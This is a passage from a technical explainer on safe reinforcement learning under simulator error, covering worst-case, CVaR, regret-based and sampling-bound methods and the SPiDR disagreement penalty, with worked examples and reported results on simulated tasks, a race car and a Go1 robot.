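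On the five tasks that Queeney and Benosman used, policies trained this way met the limit in 87 per cent of tests, against 80 per cent for the risk-averse method. Their safety costs averaged 0.34 times those of ordinary safe training. The alterations averaged 2 per cent of each step's movement, whereas the risk-averse method used random changes of up to 20 per cent. Training on small errors that always point in the dangerous direction can evidently make a policy more cautious than training on larger errors that partly cancel out.

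An adversary that took over the controls 10 per cent of the time did about as well, with 88 per cent of tests within the limit. But its reward was 0.95 times that of ordinary safe training, compared with 1.06 times when the next states were altered. Unlike altering the records afterwards, the adversary also caused real collisions and overruns during training, which would matter when training on hardware.

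The remaining 13 per cent of failures do not contradict the theory, because some test machines may have been outside the set. They show that the guarantee depends on a radius the researchers had to choose.

### When no useful policy passes

A large enough set can leave no acceptable policy. For example, a total-variation ball might let the adversary move 1 per cent of the probability to any state at each step, including a crash. Over 100 steps, even a parked car that is perfectly safe in reality would then have a 63 per cent chance of crashing in the worst case, and no driving policy could reduce that risk.

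*Robust Safety-Critical Control for Dynamic Robotics* (2020) describes the same dilemma for a controller that solves a small optimisation problem at every moment. The robot may break its limit if the assumed error is too small, and the problem may have no solution if the assumed error is too large. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape* (2021) likewise warns that a set that is too broad, or that omits the true dynamics, allows guarantees only for trivial limits.

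In other cases a policy meets the limit in the worst simulated system only by doing nothing. Zubia and colleagues observe that standing still is safe in many environments whatever the physics, but that a learner learns nothing from it. They gave their robot a bonus for moving around. Such a bonus can steer training away from idleness and towards a useful safe policy, but only if one exists.

Defenders of the worst-case requirement can answer that finding no safe policy is useful, because it shows engineers that they do not yet know enough to promise safety. An average would have hidden this. This is also how As and colleagues view infeasibility in their own method, and they see only two remedies, a better simulator or careful learning on the real system. With a better simulator, engineers can use a smaller set of simulated systems, which allows policies that the larger set excluded.

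Requiring the limit to hold in the worst simulated system may also reduce performance less than critics expect. The policies of Queeney and colleagues usually scored lower than ordinary ones on the training machine, but 6 per cent higher on average across the altered machines. A policy that avoids falling over on an unfamiliar body also gets more of its task done.

A more practical reply is to shrink the set until a policy passes, and Zubia and colleagues suggest searching for the largest radius at which one does. This gives the most protection the method can offer, but the radius then reflects what the robot can achieve rather than what the engineers believe about the real machine. If they have measured errors of up to 5 centimetres and a policy passes only at 3, the guarantee does not cover the machine they measured.

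Engineers can also give up protection against the most extreme systems. Suppose they fix a policy and then compute its cost in 99 randomly drawn simulators. By the same symmetry argument as for the validators, a hundredth simulator drawn the same way has at most a 1 per cent chance of producing a higher cost than all the others. If the engineers ignore the four highest costs, the chance of exceeding the fifth highest is at most 5 per cent. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) develops bounds of this kind for cases where the performance in each sampled system is known only approximately. Such bounds prevent one extreme simulator from determining the policy, but they hold only for systems drawn in the same way as the samples, so the 1 per cent bound does not apply to a real car that can skid if none of the sampled cars can.

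## Limiting the worst few per cent of cases, or regret

Engineers can limit the average cost over the most dangerous few per cent of systems, rather than the cost in the average system or the worst one. For reward, they can compare what the policy earns in each system with what the best policy for that system would earn, which keeps systems where no policy does well from dominating the training.

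### The average over the worst tenth

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean cost over the fraction α of systems in which the policy costs most:

CVaR(π) = minimum over t of { t + (1/α) × Eμ[ max( C(π, ξ) − t, 0 ) ] }.

The best t is the cost that the policy exceeds in a fraction α of systems. The second term adds the average amount by which the costs in that fraction exceed t. With α = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst case.

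The race car with cost 10 + 20(ξ − 0.5) has an average cost of 10 on both throttle ranges, 0.4–0.6 and 0.1–0.9, but its CVaR at α = 10 per cent is higher on the wider range. On 0.4–0.6, the worst tenth of throttles runs from 0.58 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.59, so the CVaR is 11.8. On 0.1–0.9, the worst tenth runs from 0.82 to 0.9, with a mean of 0.86, so the CVaR is 17.2.

With this limit, widening the range does make the policy more cautious. If the budget is 10 and retraining multiplies the cost by the same factor at every throttle, a real car with a throttle of 0.6 has a cost of about 7.0 after training on the wide range and about 10.2 after training on the narrow one. The second figure is slightly over budget because the real car is at the dangerous edge of the narrow range, and milder cars in the worst tenth partly offset its cost.

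Adding easy settings has little effect on the CVaR. Extending the range downwards from 0.4–0.6 to 0.2–0.6 cuts the average from 10 to 8, but the CVaR only from 11.8 to 11.6.

CVaR also resists dilution, but only to a limited extent. In the three-parameter example, a combination with a probability of 1 per cent has a cost of 400. If every other setting has a cost of about 7, the CVaR is about 46. Doubling all three ranges lowers the CVaR to about 12, which still exceeds the budget of 10, although the average of about 7.5 does not. Doubling them again lowers the CVaR to about 7.6, so the dangerous policy is then within budget on both measures.

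A CVaR limit gives two guarantees that a limit on the average lacks. If the CVaR is at most d, then at most a fraction α of the systems drawn from μ can have a cost above d. The average cost also stays within d for any fleet in which no setting is more than 1/α times as common as in μ, because CVaR is the highest average cost such a fleet could have. For example, if three ranges matched the fleet and each is doubled for training, the real settings are eight times as common in the fleet as in training. A CVaR limit on the worst eighth of systems would still keep that fleet's average cost within budget.

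### Unlucky cars and unlucky runs

The worst tenth can mean the worst tenth of cars or the worst tenth of runs. Suppose that in one fleet, one car in twenty has a cost of 90 on every run and the others have no cost. In another fleet, every car has a cost of 90 on one run in twenty and no cost on the rest. Across all runs, both fleets have the same distribution of costs, with an average of 4.5, which is within a budget of 5.

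For the worst tenth of cars, though, the mean expected cost is 45 in the first fleet and 4.5 in the second. If the limit applies to each car's expected cost, every car in the second fleet is acceptable, but some cars in the first are at 18 times the limit. To tell the fleets apart, a training program must average several runs of each simulated car before ranking them. If it ranks single runs, the worst tenth of runs has a mean cost of 45 in both fleets, and training makes the second fleet more cautious than the limit requires.

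Queeney and Benosman use *model uncertainty* for uncertainty about which system one is dealing with, and *aleatoric uncertainty* for randomness within a single system. They note that risk-sensitive reinforcement learning usually addresses aleatoric uncertainty. Such methods offer little protection when the simulator's physics is wrong. If a simulated car never skids in a corner, the policy has no unlucky runs there from which to learn to slow down.

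### Weighting bad outcomes at every step

Queeney and Benosman apply their risk measure to model uncertainty but take ordinary averages over the randomness within each system. They apply the measure at every step instead of once per run.

1. The program takes a recorded step from one ordinary simulator, consisting of a state, an action and the next state.
2. It makes five copies of the next state, each with its own random stretching or shrinking of up to 20 per cent.
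3. The cost critic predicts the future cost from each altered state.
4. The program sorts the five predictions and takes a weighted average, with the most weight on the highest. It adds the step's own cost and trains the critic to predict the result.

The weights come from the Wang transform, a rule developed for pricing financial and insurance risks. At the strength Queeney and Benosman used, the highest of the five predictions gets about 46 per cent of the weight and the others get about 23, 15, 10 and 6 per cent. If the predictions are 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4, the plain average is 8 and the weighted average is about 9.9. CVaR could be used instead, and at a level of 20 per cent or less it would put all the weight on the highest prediction. The reward critic learns in the same way, but with the most weight on the lowest predicted reward.

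The method needs only one training environment because the program creates the variation by altering records. Engineers don't have to build simulators with different physics or let an adversary disturb the machine. They could even use records from a real machine for which they have no good simulator.

Queeney and Benosman prove that the exact version of this problem is equivalent to a worst-case problem. In the worst-case problem, an adversary reweights the distribution over next-state models, separately for each state and action and within limits set by the risk measure, to maximise the average cost. The policy must stay within budget under the worst such reweighting. Training therefore provides the same protection as a worst-case method without searching for the worst distribution.

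The equivalence relies on rectangularity, so CVaR applied at each step can overstate the danger, as a rectangular worst case can. On the track with the hill and the ramp, suppose a tenth of cars have strong motors and a tenth have weak ones. The worst tenth of cars then has a mean cost of 10, but a 10 per cent CVaR applied at each step gives 20.

Applying the risk measure at every step also has an advantage, because the extra weight on bad outcomes shifts each step in the dangerous direction. Small errors then add up, as they would under a persistent fault, instead of partly cancelling out. This may be why the weighted version met the limit more often than the plain average. It was also at least as safe as ordinary domain randomisation in four of the five tasks.

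But reweighting can only make an outcome more likely if the alterations already produce it. The alterations are proportional to the recorded change, so a component that did not change stays fixed. For example, if a simulated car drives exactly parallel to one side of the arena, no altered copy shows it drifting sideways. Queeney and Benosman acknowledge that the protection depends on the distribution and the risk measure that the engineers choose.

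### Testing a finished policy on fresh simulators

Engineers can also keep the training method unchanged and test the finished policy on fresh draws from μ, as with the 99 simulators, but count how often the policy's expected cost exceeds the budget.

Suppose that more than 1 per cent of the systems in μ break the limit. A fresh draw then passes with a probability below 0.99, and n independent draws all pass with a probability below 0.99ⁿ. To bring this down to 0.1 per cent, the engineers need

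n ≥ ln(0.001) / ln(0.99) ≈ 687.3,

or 688 draws. If all 688 pass, they can state with 99.9 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of systems violate the limit. The confidence describes the test: a policy that violates the limit more often than that would pass less than once in 1,000 such tests. To show that at most 0.1 per cent of systems violate the limit, they would need 6,905 draws.

These numbers are the same whether the simulator has one uncertain parameter or a hundred, so the test is practical for complicated machines. However, widening the ranges can make the test more likely to miss a danger. Doubling the ranges for motor, floor and delay raises the chance that all 688 draws miss the dangerous combination from about 0.1 per cent to 42 per cent.

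The engineers must also finalise the policy before they draw the settings. If they test 100 bad policies and keep any that passes, they could have an almost 10 per cent chance of keeping at least one.

The engineers can only estimate the expected cost in each sampled system. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* therefore uses recorded runs to put an interval around every transition probability in each sampled system, then computes the policy's worst performance within those intervals. The final bound allows for a few of the intervals being wrong.

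In one test problem, a drone had to reach a target without hitting obstacles in varying weather. The researchers trained on 300 sampled conditions and tested on another 300. They could state with 99 per cent confidence that the chance of success would fall below 71 per cent in at most 2.7 per cent of new conditions. The observed share was about 0.3 per cent. The bound would have been about 1.5 per cent if they had known the performance in each sample exactly, so part of the gap comes from estimating it.

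### Enforcing the limit on every sampled system

The test can reject a policy but does not help to find a better one. In the scenario approach, which the control theorists Calafiore and Campi described in 2006, engineers draw N systems from μ and look for the best policy that meets the limit in every one. *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models* (2023) notes that researchers have since used the approach to check the robustness of neural networks and the safety of dynamical systems whose equations are unknown.

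The 688-draw calculation does not apply here, because the optimiser has fitted the policy to the samples. The guarantee depends on the number of *support constraints*, which are samples whose individual removal would change the solution.

Suppose a problem with N + 1 sampled systems never has more than k support constraints, and we set one system aside and train on the other N. If the policy breaks the limit in the system set aside, adding that system would change the solution, so it must be a support constraint. By the same symmetry argument as for the 99 simulators, the chance of a violation is at most k/(N + 1), averaged over repeated sampling. With 200 training systems and at most 10 support constraints, this bound is about 5 per cent.

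*Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) applies the idea to decision problems with a finite number of states, where unknown parameters set the probabilities of moving between them. The program repeatedly finds the sampled system in which the current policy does worst and adjusts the policy to do better there. It then counts the systems that tie for worst to bound the risk on a newly sampled system.

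The experiments used 200 samples and a confidence of 99.999 per cent. Training finished on ten test problems. The upper bound on the share of new systems that would fall short was between 15 and 52 per cent for nine of them, and 100 per cent for the tenth, which guarantees nothing. The observed share was never above 10 per cent. If a finished policy had passed all of 200 fresh tests, the bound at the same confidence would have been 5.6 per cent, but that requires a second set of samples.

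Rickard and colleagues also measured how much weaker the guarantees become when every transition is treated separately, as in rectangular methods. In three versions of a drone task, the rectangular method could guarantee success with probabilities of only 6.5, 1.2 and 5.0 per cent in the sampled systems. Treating each sampled system as a whole raised these figures to 19.5, 10.2 and 44.4 per cent, but the computation took 16 to 26 hours instead of about four minutes.

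According to Rickard and colleagues, policies with unlimited memory can do best on the sampled systems but worse on new ones, because they overfit. A large neural network raises a similar concern because its training may depend on nearly every sample. Counting the samples that mattered is difficult, so testing on fresh draws is usually the easier way to get a bound.

Every guarantee from sampling, whether by testing or the scenario approach, holds only for settings drawn from μ. If some settings are eight times as common among real machines as in μ, a bound of 1 per cent becomes 8 per cent. The bounds also do not cover physics that no setting reproduces. In the two-action example from As and colleagues, the unsafe action would pass a million simulated tests and still go over budget in reality. The same mathematics would apply to real machines if engineers tested a random sample of them, but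 the evidence would then no longer come from simulation.

### Regret and hopeless environments

Training for worst-case reward can concentrate on systems in which no policy can succeed. If some simulated pegs are too large for the hole, as in one experiment by Chebotar and colleagues, every policy has a worst-case reward of zero, which gives no reason to prefer one policy to another.

Regret avoids this by measuring the shortfall from the best policy for each system:

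regret(π, ξ) = maximum over π′ of J(π′, ξ) − J(π, ξ).

Minimax regret training aims to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret across systems. If no policy can earn any reward in a system, every policy has zero regret there, so that system does not affect the choice.

Suppose 80 per cent of systems are easy, 10 per cent hard and 10 per cent hopeless, with best possible rewards of 10, 4 and 0. Policy A earns 10, 0 and 0, while policy B earns 8, 3 and 0. A has the higher average reward, 8.0 against 6.7, and both have a worst case of zero. A's largest regret is 4, in the hard systems, and B's is 2, in the easy ones, so B is better by minimax regret.

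Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues observed this fixation in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), using simulated mazes in which a mouse had to reach some cheese. Walls made the cheese unreachable in about 18 per cent of the ordinary mazes. When an adversary chose mazes to minimise the mouse's reward, such mazes made up around 80 per cent of its collection in most versions of the experiment. The resulting policies did badly even in ordinary mazes.

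### Pursuing the wrong goal after deployment

The study is mainly about *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a proxy for the intended goal. In the maze, the cheese is usually in the top left corner during training, so a mouse that always runs to the corner gets nearly as much reward as one that looks for the cheese. When the cheese is somewhere else, the first mouse still runs skilfully to the corner.

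Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training on average reward can accept a policy that pursues a proxy instead of the intended goal. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and training stops within ε of the best average, this can happen when the two goals conflict in at most a fraction ε of the training mazes, because the policy then loses at most ε on average. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training mazes, a mouse that seeks the corner loses at most 0.01 on average in training. After deployment, it could lose almost all the reward if the cheese is never in the corner.

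Minimax regret rules this out in theory. In the study's basic model, the policy can observe which maze it is in, so an ideal policy has zero regret in every maze. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every maze, and in any mixture of mazes it might meet in deployment. The race car's policy cannot observe its throttle, so there may be no policy with zero regret at every setting. If so, the guarantee is weaker by the regret that no policy can avoid. The guarantee also assumes that training can reach the mazes where the goals conflict and that the reward is correct there.

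The experiments used three grid worlds. One had the cheese in a corner and another had it on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and keys were scarce in most training mazes but plentiful in the tests. Agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the proxy goal until it conflicted with the intended goal in about 10 per cent of the training mazes in the corner and chest tasks, and in about 1 per cent in the dish task. More training helped only a little. In the dish task, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomisation did not match the results of most of the regret methods after 200 million steps.

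The simpler regret method kept a collection of 4,096 mazes with high estimated regret and trained on them repeatedly. A more advanced method also made small random edits to these mazes, such as moving a wall. In the corner task, all the regret methods worked when the goals conflicted in only 1 per cent of mazes. When given the exact best reward for each maze, the editing method still performed well in all three tasks even when the goals conflicted in only 1 in 100,000 mazes.

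Regret training also fell short in several cases. As the informative mazes became rarer, the simpler method stopped finding them and the mouse pursued the proxy again. When training contained no informative mazes and the edits could not create any, the adversary had none to select. Edits that could move the cheese anywhere solved this problem.

The chest task showed a different weakness. Calculating regret requires the best possible reward, which is unknown outside small test problems. The program therefore has to estimate it, for example from the highest reward the policy has ever earned in that maze. When chests were scarce, the policy rarely earned a high reward by chance, so the estimated regret was unreliable and the editing method did worse than plain domain randomisation.

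Goal misgeneralisation and dilution both arise because rare cases hardly affect an average, but pursuing the wrong goal is a different failure from exceeding a cost budget. The corner-seeking mouse fails even though the simulator is accurate, because training did too little to favour seeking the cheese over the corner. A race car can pursue the intended goal and still exceed its cost budget because its tyres slip. Its regret for reward may even be zero, since that measure does not include cost.

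Defining regret in terms of cost, as the excess over the lowest achievable cost, would not solve the problem either. If the budget is 10 and every policy costs at least 30 on a certain machine, a policy that costs 30 there has zero regret but is 20 over budget. Ignoring cases where no policy can succeed is sensible when the aim is to learn a task, but a safety limit has to cover them, because the right decision may be not to run that machine.

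## Penalising actions on which the simulators disagree

SPiDR ("Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization"), a method by As and colleagues, applies the limit to the plain average over simulators, rather than to the worst system or the worst few per cent. It adds a penalty to the cost whenever simulators with different parameters predict different results for the same action. The method is pessimistic because it trains the policy against a deliberate overestimate of the real cost, so that errors in the model make the policy too cautious rather than unsafe. Earlier safety methods also penalised disagreement between models, but they learned those models from data, whereas SPiDR uses the randomised simulators that engineers already have.

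### One step of training

SPiDR gives each simulated race car a small group of companion simulators, whose settings come from the same training distribution μ. Each step runs as follows.

1. The policy chooses an action a in state s, and the car's own simulator computes the next state, the reward and the cost c.
2. Each companion starts from the same state, applies the same action and predicts the next state.
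3. The program computes the variance of these predictions for each component of the state, such as position or speed, and adds the variances together. The total is v(s, a).
4. The program records the cost as c + λv(s, a), where λ is a number that the engineers choose. (It is separate from the weight λ in the primal-dual method.)
5. The car moves to the state that its own simulator computed, and the program discards the companions' predictions.

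The rest of training stays the same. CRPO or the primal-dual method compares the average recorded cost with the budget d, as before.

Suppose the car accelerates hard and four companions predict speeds of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 metres per second, with identical predictions for everything else. The variance is 0.0125. With λ = 45, a value that As and colleagues used for their real car, the penalty adds 0.56 to the cost of the step. At half throttle the predictions would be half as far apart, so the variance would be a quarter as large and the penalty would be 0.14. Hard acceleration therefore uses up the budget even if the car hits nothing.

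For a simulated cart that swings up a pole, As and colleagues mapped v and found that it generally grew with the strength of the action. Whenever the cart was pushing, v was highest with the pole near upright, where a small difference in force can decide which way the pole falls. On a simulated four-legged robot, v jumped when the robot stumbled or flipped over.

### Why a large enough penalty is safe

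Ordinary training limits only the average simulated cost, which is the first term of the bound on the real cost. The simulators' one-step errors make up the second term. If training also penalises the policy for these errors, limiting the total limits both terms.

As and colleagues state this as a theorem. Suppose the penalty covers the largest one-step error of any simulator in the range Ξ, for every state and action. Then a policy whose average penalised cost is at most d has an expected cost of at most d on the real system, from its first run. The theorem assumes that the Lipschitz constant L and the simulator errors are finite, and it is useful only if some policy meets the penalised limit.

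The necessary penalty follows from the bound. Its second term is γL/(1 − γ) times an average error in which step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ. The factors of 1 − γ cancel, leaving γL times the ordinary discounted sum of the errors. A sufficient penalty at each step is therefore

γL × (largest one-step error of any simulator in Ξ).

The paper by As and colleagues gives the coefficient as γL/(1 − γ), but its proof adds up the penalties as if the coefficient were γL. The published coefficient is still safe, but it makes the penalty 10 times as large as necessary when γ = 0.9 and 100 times as large when γ = 0.99.

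In the two-action example, with its budget of 5.4, the penalty for either action is 0.9 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.9.

| Action | Simulated cost | Penalty | Penalised cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 5.4 | 0.9 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| a₂ | 4.5 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Training now rejects a₁ and accepts a₂, the only safe choice. With the larger coefficient, the penalty would be 9, and training would reject both actions.

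### From disagreement to the real error

Engineers cannot calculate this penalty, because it depends on the real dynamics. SPiDR uses λv in its place. In their conference presentation, As and colleagues call disagreement "a good heuristic", and the paper gives conditions under which it is more than that. With n companions, the following holds with high probability:

largest one-step error ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n.

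The number ε measures how far reality and the individual simulators may lie from the mixture of all the simulators, and C₁ to C₄ are constants.

The proof compares both the simulated next state and the real one with the average of the companions' predictions. The distance from the simulated state to the real one is at most the distance from the simulated state to this average plus the distance from the average to the real state. The companions' predictions show how large the first distance usually is but not the second. If reality resembles the mixture of simulators, though, the real next state should usually be about as far from the average as the simulated ones are.

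The result therefore depends on the following assumptions:

- *Reality lies near the mixture.* The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the mixture to the real next-state distribution is at most ε.
- *The range is not overly large.* The same limit applies to every simulator in Ξ.
- *The set of states is bounded.* No two states are more than a fixed distance apart.
- *The predictions have some spread.* Their average distance from their mean is at least some positive number c₃, for every state and action.

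The last assumption is also why a single λ can cover the terms that do not contain v. If the average distance is at least c₃, then v is at least c₃², so v times a large enough number exceeds any fixed remainder. But when c₃ is small, that number may have to be very large.

As and colleagues consider these assumptions mild because engineers choose Ξ using knowledge of the real system, and because real machines are noisy. But the first assumption fails when the real car can skid and the simulators are noiseless bicycle models, because the divergence is then infinite. The result therefore does not cover the structural mismatch in the race-car task.

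The terms that depend on n are also too large to be useful in practice. One of them depends on the number of possible states, and with 1,000 states and 8 companions it is more than 30 times the largest possible distance between two states. Bringing it below that distance would take about 37,000 companions, so the case for small groups has to come from experiments.

### When every simulator makes the same mistake

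If the simulators are deterministic and all make the same wrong prediction, they don't disagree, so v is zero and SPiDR gives no more protection than ordinary domain randomisation.

This could happen on the race car. Suppose throttle strength is the only randomised parameter and the car enters a corner at 3 metres per second with the throttle closed. Throttle strength then has no effect, so every bicycle model predicts the same arc. The penalty is zero, although a real car on a slick floor would slide wide. SPiDR may still prevent the skid, because it discourages the hard acceleration that brought the car to that speed, but it does not penalise the dangerous turn itself.

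The assumption about spread rules this case out in theory. Engineers could satisfy it by adding the same random noise to every simulator, but that would raise the penalty equally for all actions, so the policy would have no particular reason to avoid fast corners. Companion simulators with different physics should help more, because if a few of them had even a rough model of tyre forces, they would disagree with the bicycle models mainly in fast corners. The state-dependent random torques that Cha and colleagues used on their walking robot could help in a similar way.

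The opposite error is also possible, because v includes randomness within each simulator. In the two-action example, all the simulators are identical, but their predictions still differ because the next state is random. With many companions, v is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for a₁ and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a₂, so the safe action, a₂, gets a slightly higher penalty.

With λ = 3.6, the penalised costs are about 6.3 for a₁ and exactly 5.4 for a₂, so SPiDR correctly chooses a₂. With a larger λ, it accepts neither action. With a smaller λ, it accepts policies that sometimes choose a₁ at random, and these go over budget in reality. The right value of λ cannot be determined from the simulators, because v would be the same if reality matched them exactly, and a₁ would then be safe.

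Also, v does not reflect the consequences of an error. A spread of 5 centimetres adds the same penalty in an empty arena as beside a wall, because λ is the same everywhere. As et al. acknowledge that the policy may stay out of rewarding regions that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

### Why a wider range now adds caution

The variance of a uniformly drawn throttle parameter grows with the square of the range's width. If the predicted speed is proportional to it, widening the range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 makes the variance of the predictions 16 times as large. The penalised cost therefore rises even if the average cost is unchanged.

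The race car has an expected cost of 10 + 20(ξ − 0.5), a budget of 10 and a real throttle of 0.6. Suppose the penalty adds 0.5 to the expected cost on the original range, and retraining reduces cost and penalty by the same factor. The results are as follows.

| Throttle range | Average simulated cost | Penalty | Real cost after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 10 | 0.5 | 11.4 |
| 0.1–0.9 | 10 | 8 | 6.7 |
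| 0.4–0.8 | 12 | 2 | 8.6 |
| 0.2–0.6 | 8 | 2 | 12.0 |

The wide range makes the car much safer because of the penalty. Without it, the real cost would stay at 12 on both of the first two ranges. However, extending the range only towards weak motors makes the real car more dangerous than the original range did, because the penalty rises by 1.5 but the average cost falls by 2. SPiDR still averages over simulators, so easy settings can offset part of the added caution.

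The penalty may also grow faster than necessary. If the true throttle is 0.5 and the one-step error is proportional to the distance from it, widening the range to 0.1–0.9 makes the largest error 4 times as large, while v becomes 16 times as large. Halving the width halves that error but quarters v, so a λ that suits a wide range may be too small for a narrow one.

In a simulated pole-balancing task, As and colleagues tried several ranges of motor strength and nine values of λ from 0 to 0.95. With λ = 0.6, the policy met its limit on every range but lost some reward, and how much it lost depended on the range. This supports keeping λ fixed when the range changes. If engineers instead lower λ to keep the typical penalty constant, they cancel the extra caution the wider range would bring.

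### Results on six simulated tasks

As and colleagues compared SPiDR with training on a single simulator, ordinary domain randomisation, and the risk-averse method of Queeney and Benosman. They trained each method with five random seeds and tested it on systems that differed from the training simulators.

| Task | Safety limit | Varied in training | Changed only at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | Cart position | Motor strength | Pole length |
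| Two-legged walking | Joint speeds | Motor strength | Torso length |
| Four-legged running | Joint angles | Strength of some motors | Torso density, friction, strength of the turning motors |
| Humanoid walking | Joint angles | Hip motor strength | Friction, knee motor strength |
| Reaching a target among hazards | Contact with vases and hazard zones | Motor strength | Mass, joint damping |
| Race car | Collisions and leaving the arena | Throttle strength | Tyre forces, detailed motor dynamics |

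SPiDR stayed within the limit in all six tasks, while domain randomisation and single-simulator training exceeded it in all six. The risk-averse method did about as well as SPiDR on the first four, but only SPiDR met the limit on the race car.

These results are encouraging because the companions did not vary the features that changed at test. The spread caused by motor strength was still a good enough signal of the risk from a longer pole or a heavier body, plausibly because forceful actions magnify both kinds of difference, so avoiding them reduces both. As and colleagues also compared the average penalty with the measured gap between training and test costs. The penalty was larger in every task, though only barely for the humanoid, where SPiDR also earned close to the best possible reward.

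They varied the number of companions from 1 to 128 on the three walking and running tasks. With 8 or more, the policies met the limit in all three tasks. Adding companions hardly affected the reward, and training with up to 32 took only slightly longer.

Small groups can work because training uses the average penalty over many steps, so random errors in v tend to cancel out. A consistent underestimate remains, because the variance among n predictions is on average 1 − 1/n times its value in a very large group. This factor is zero for one companion, half for two and seven eighths for eight.

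The penalty also worked for a policy that saw only camera images. The program computed the disagreement from the full simulated state. On the pole task, the image-based policy met its limit, and training took about 33 minutes instead of 30.

### Trials on a real car and a walking robot

As and colleagues then tested policies on the real race car and on a Unitree Go1, a dog-sized four-legged robot, with five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1. For both machines, policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but broke it by a wide margin in reality, while those trained with SPiDR met it in both.

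A motion-capture system tracked the car, which started each run from roughly the same place. SPiDR also did better at the task. Cars trained with ordinary domain randomisation often overshot the goal, but the slower SPiDR cars did not.

The Go1 had to follow commands to walk forwards or sideways and to turn. Each time step incurred a cost of 1 if any joint had moved beyond 75 per cent of its upper or lower limit, because extreme joint angles can make the legs collide and damage the robot. One reason As and colleagues chose this constraint is that the robot measures its joint angles reliably. Every policy received the same sequence of commands. From simulation to reality, the reward fell by a similar amount with SPiDR and with ordinary domain randomisation, so SPiDR's extra caution did not noticeably impair walking.

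The main experiments used SAC, which learns from a store of past steps. A repeat of the Go1 experiment used PPO, which learns from fresh runs of the current policy. Again, SPiDR met the limit on the robot, while ordinary domain randomisation met it only in simulation. This is good evidence that the benefit does not depend on one learning algorithm.

The risk-averse method followed the commands in only 12 ± 4.8 per cent of its Go1 trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all of its trials. But the comparison is uneven because the risk-averse method used its default settings and trained on a single simulator without randomised physics, which As and colleagues think is the main reason it fell. They note that engineers could combine the method with domain randomisation, but they did not test this. The trials therefore provide little evidence on whether a disagreement penalty is better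 than extra weight on bad outcomes when both methods train on varied simulators.

The trials also measure only average cost. If a policy has a high-cost accident in one run out of twenty, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of ten trials will include one. The difference from ordinary domain randomisation is large enough to be convincing on two machines, but the trials cannot show that high-cost runs are rare.

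### Tightening the budget instead

A simpler form of pessimism is to train with a smaller budget than the real one. If the real budget is 10, engineers could train with a budget of 5 and hope that the gap between simulation and reality is less than 5.

This works in the two-action example. Cutting the budget from 5.4 to 4.5 rules out a₁ and allows a₂, because the simulators underestimate both actions by the same 0.9. In general, cutting the budget by a fixed amount is equivalent to applying the same penalty at every step, whatever the car is doing.

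The equivalence is a weakness when errors differ between behaviours. Suppose a fast route has a simulated cost of 0 but a real cost of 20, because the car skids into an obstacle that it narrowly misses in simulation. A slow route has a simulated cost of 4 and a real cost of 5. If the true limit is 10, only the slow route is safe. Reducing the budget cannot exclude the fast route, because its simulated cost is 0, and a budget below 4 would exclude the slow route. A penalty for disagreement can exclude the fast route and still allow the slow one if the simulators disagree more on the fast route.

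As and colleagues tested reduced budgets of 7.5 and 0 on the real race car. Both lowered the real cost, but neither brought it within the limit. With a budget of zero, training never produced a policy that met the limit, even in simulation. They cite earlier work in which CRPO and primal-dual methods also had difficulty with zero budgets.

The failure at zero is therefore partly due to the training program, and a budget between 0 and 7.5 might have worked better. On this car, two simple cuts were not enough, but a penalty that varied with the state and action was enough.

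### Choosing the size of the penalty

The theory shows that a suitable λ exists but does not give its value, which depends on L and on how much reality differs from the simulators. As and colleagues recommend the following procedure.

1. Train in simulation and record the typical size of v.
2. Choose a range of λ values for which λv is about as large as the ordinary cost of an unsafe step. If that cost is 1 and v is typically 0.02, λ should be around 50.
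3. Test a policy trained with the largest λ on the real machine, then lower λ step by step until the real cost is close to the budget.

On the race car, As and colleagues tried λ values of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65, and the policy trained with 45 met the limit while driving well. They say the first deployment is safe if the initial λ is large enough, which engineers can judge from prior knowledge such as how accurate their simulator is. The safety of the first run therefore depends on that judgement. Later runs use real data to recover performance, so the final policy is no longer trained only in simulation.

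The last reductions in λ are the riskiest, because they bring the real cost close to the budget and a few trials give only an imprecise estimate of that cost. Suppose the budget is 10 and a policy's true expected cost is 11, with a standard deviation of 5 between runs. If the costs are roughly normally distributed, the average of five trials has about a 33 per cent chance of being 10 or less. If it is, the engineers would accept the policy and might lower λ again.

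The λ that works on one machine is a poor guide to the λ another needs. The value that worked on every range was 0.6 in the pole-balancing task and 45 on the car. One reason is that v adds up squared quantities in different units, such as metres and radians. Expressing positions in centimetres instead of metres multiplies their part of v by 10,000 without changing the physics.

If λ is too large, the policy may stop attempting the task. The simulators' predictions usually differ little for a motionless machine, so standing still can be the easiest way to meet the penalised limit.

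### Re-tests by other researchers

Han and Feng (2026) observed such stops in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, when they compared SPiDR with their own method. They trained policies in 2,048 simulators and tested them in 64 new ones outside the training distribution, with ten random seeds each. The two tasks were to reach a target among hazards and to drive behind a human-driven car. Average costs and rewards at test were as follows.

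| Training method | Hazards: cost (limit 10) | Hazards: reward | Driving: cost (limit 20) | Driving: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single simulator | 29.6 | 91.4 | 31.0 | 284 |
| Domain randomisation | 35.9 | 83.2 | 21.6 | 405 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43.4 | 18.5 | 280 |

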